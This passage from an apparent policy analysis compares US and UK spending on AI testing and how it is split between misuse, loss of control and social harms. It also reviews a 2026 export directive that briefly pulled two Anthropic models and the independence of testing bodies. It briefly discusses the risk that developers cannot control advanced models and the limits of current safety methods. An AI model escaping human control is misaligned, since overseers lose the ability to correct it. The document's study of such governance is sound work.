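The last ratio is the least reliable because the group's money also covers drone airframes and logistics, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of it depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress. The first two rows rest on counts that disagree. For roughly 2022 and 2023, GovWin IQ's total implies several times the $675 million that Denford and colleagues found, probably because their search for two terms missed many contracts. Agencies may not know the true figure either, since officials told Congress's auditors that AI costs were hard to understand, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

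A more basic problem is that the centre is not the government's only tester. The NSA and the Department of Energy also test models, and the armed forces test what they buy. The United States publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending, so outsiders cannot add the NSA's spending on testing to the comparison. The ratios therefore compare purchases with public, independent testing, not with all spending on safety. In any case, testing a model should cost far less than equipping an army with it.

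Comparable British figures for defence purchases are lacking, so the nearest comparison is with research funding. The funding agency UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year, about six times the AI Security Institute's regular budget.

### Which dangers get the money

Misuse by criminals or hostile states, loss of control over a model, and social harms such as lost jobs require different kinds of work. Britain's October 2026 package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), put most of its new safety and security money into work on misuse.

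| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Biological threats | £165 million |
| Cyber defence | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute, for testing and research on AI risks in general | £120 million |
| Understanding the effects on jobs | £10 million a year |

The government gave no period for the first three sums, so they cannot be compared exactly with the fourth. Loss of control has no funding line of its own, but the institute's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to keep advanced systems under control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

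The American request focuses more on rivals and misuse. Gates and Szakal list cyber, chemical and biological threats, the study of advanced Chinese models and the assessment of AI progress. Their list does not include loss of control, although a test for cyber abilities could reveal a model that its developer cannot control. They say the expansion is meant to bring faster innovation and American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

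The threats a government prioritises affect how much it restrains AI developers. It can answer many biological and cyber threats by strengthening its defences, with better disease surveillance or faster software repairs, while developers carry on as before. If a developer cannot control its model, the government has fewer alternatives to delaying it. Larger security budgets may therefore make a country safer from criminals without slowing frontier AI development.

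Civilian departments still handle most social harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Ministers imposed the ban without secret tests or a security agency in charge, although it limits a use of AI and not the development of more capable models.

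### Whether anyone has held back a domestic model

The clearest American case came in June 2026. An export-control directive from the Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, from the market, according to InternetUA's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Commerce lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans.

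This briefly restrained a domestic system. Export controls usually don't restrict American developers, but a limit on foreign access could restrict a company that couldn't reliably separate its foreign users from its American ones. InternetUA calls the directive obscure, which makes the motive hard to judge. Lutnick's explanation suggests safety was the reason. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and there is no sign that it held competitors to the same standard.

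Supporters of security powers can cite the case as a real example, but it is not an example of security ownership, because a civilian department acted, using a law partly meant for national security. The department's own testing centre was not central to the affair, as InternetUA points out. The directive also did not stop Anthropic from training a successor.

The NSA reportedly arranged a pause in cryptography research. This is closer to what supporters of security ownership have in mind, but outsiders cannot tell what would have happened if a company had refused.

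Britain's institute has much more money than the American centre but no power to block a release. In September 2026, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

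In the same speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four for thousands of mills. He argued from this that laws need experts behind them. Experts also need laws behind them. The four inspectors could enter a mill and enforce the rules. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred specialists, but they can test a model only by agreement and cannot stop its release. EPA's ozone team was small, like the inspectorate, but the agency could write binding rules.

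### Independence, staff and changes of government

A testing body can gain money and attention by moving closer to political power, and some people hope the American centre in Washington will do so. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios had already told Congress in January that the centre could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

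The drawbacks are easier to see so far. The centre stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. They have no public example, but one would be hard to find while the results stay unpublished.

The centre has also lost two directors since April. That month the administration appointed Collin Burns and removed him within days. According to Washington Post sources cited by InternetUA, officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Few people outside the leading companies know how to test frontier models. If the government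 rules out people who have worked for a company the president dislikes, it will struggle to hire experts at any salary.

Hiring from industry also carries a risk. The British institute's chief technology officer once led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience makes the institute better at its job, but some of them may later want to return to industry. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the government's new biosecurity lab up to £200 million in free use of their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. A minister who relies on this support may be slower to restrict the companies that provide it. Security ownership would not remove this problem, since the Pentagon depends on the same suppliers.

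Most of the American centre's troubles came from the White House and the Commerce Department, not from the intelligence agencies, so those troubles are weak evidence against security ownership itself. A defence or intelligence agency might have protected its specialists better because it has permanent staff and a larger budget. But its director would still serve the president, and its findings would be even harder for outsiders to check.

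Congress could make the centre less dependent on one administration by establishing it in law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Requiring the centre to publish its findings would also help. The ozone panels report to all the parties on a schedule the treaty sets, so a government that dislikes their findings cannot simply withhold them.
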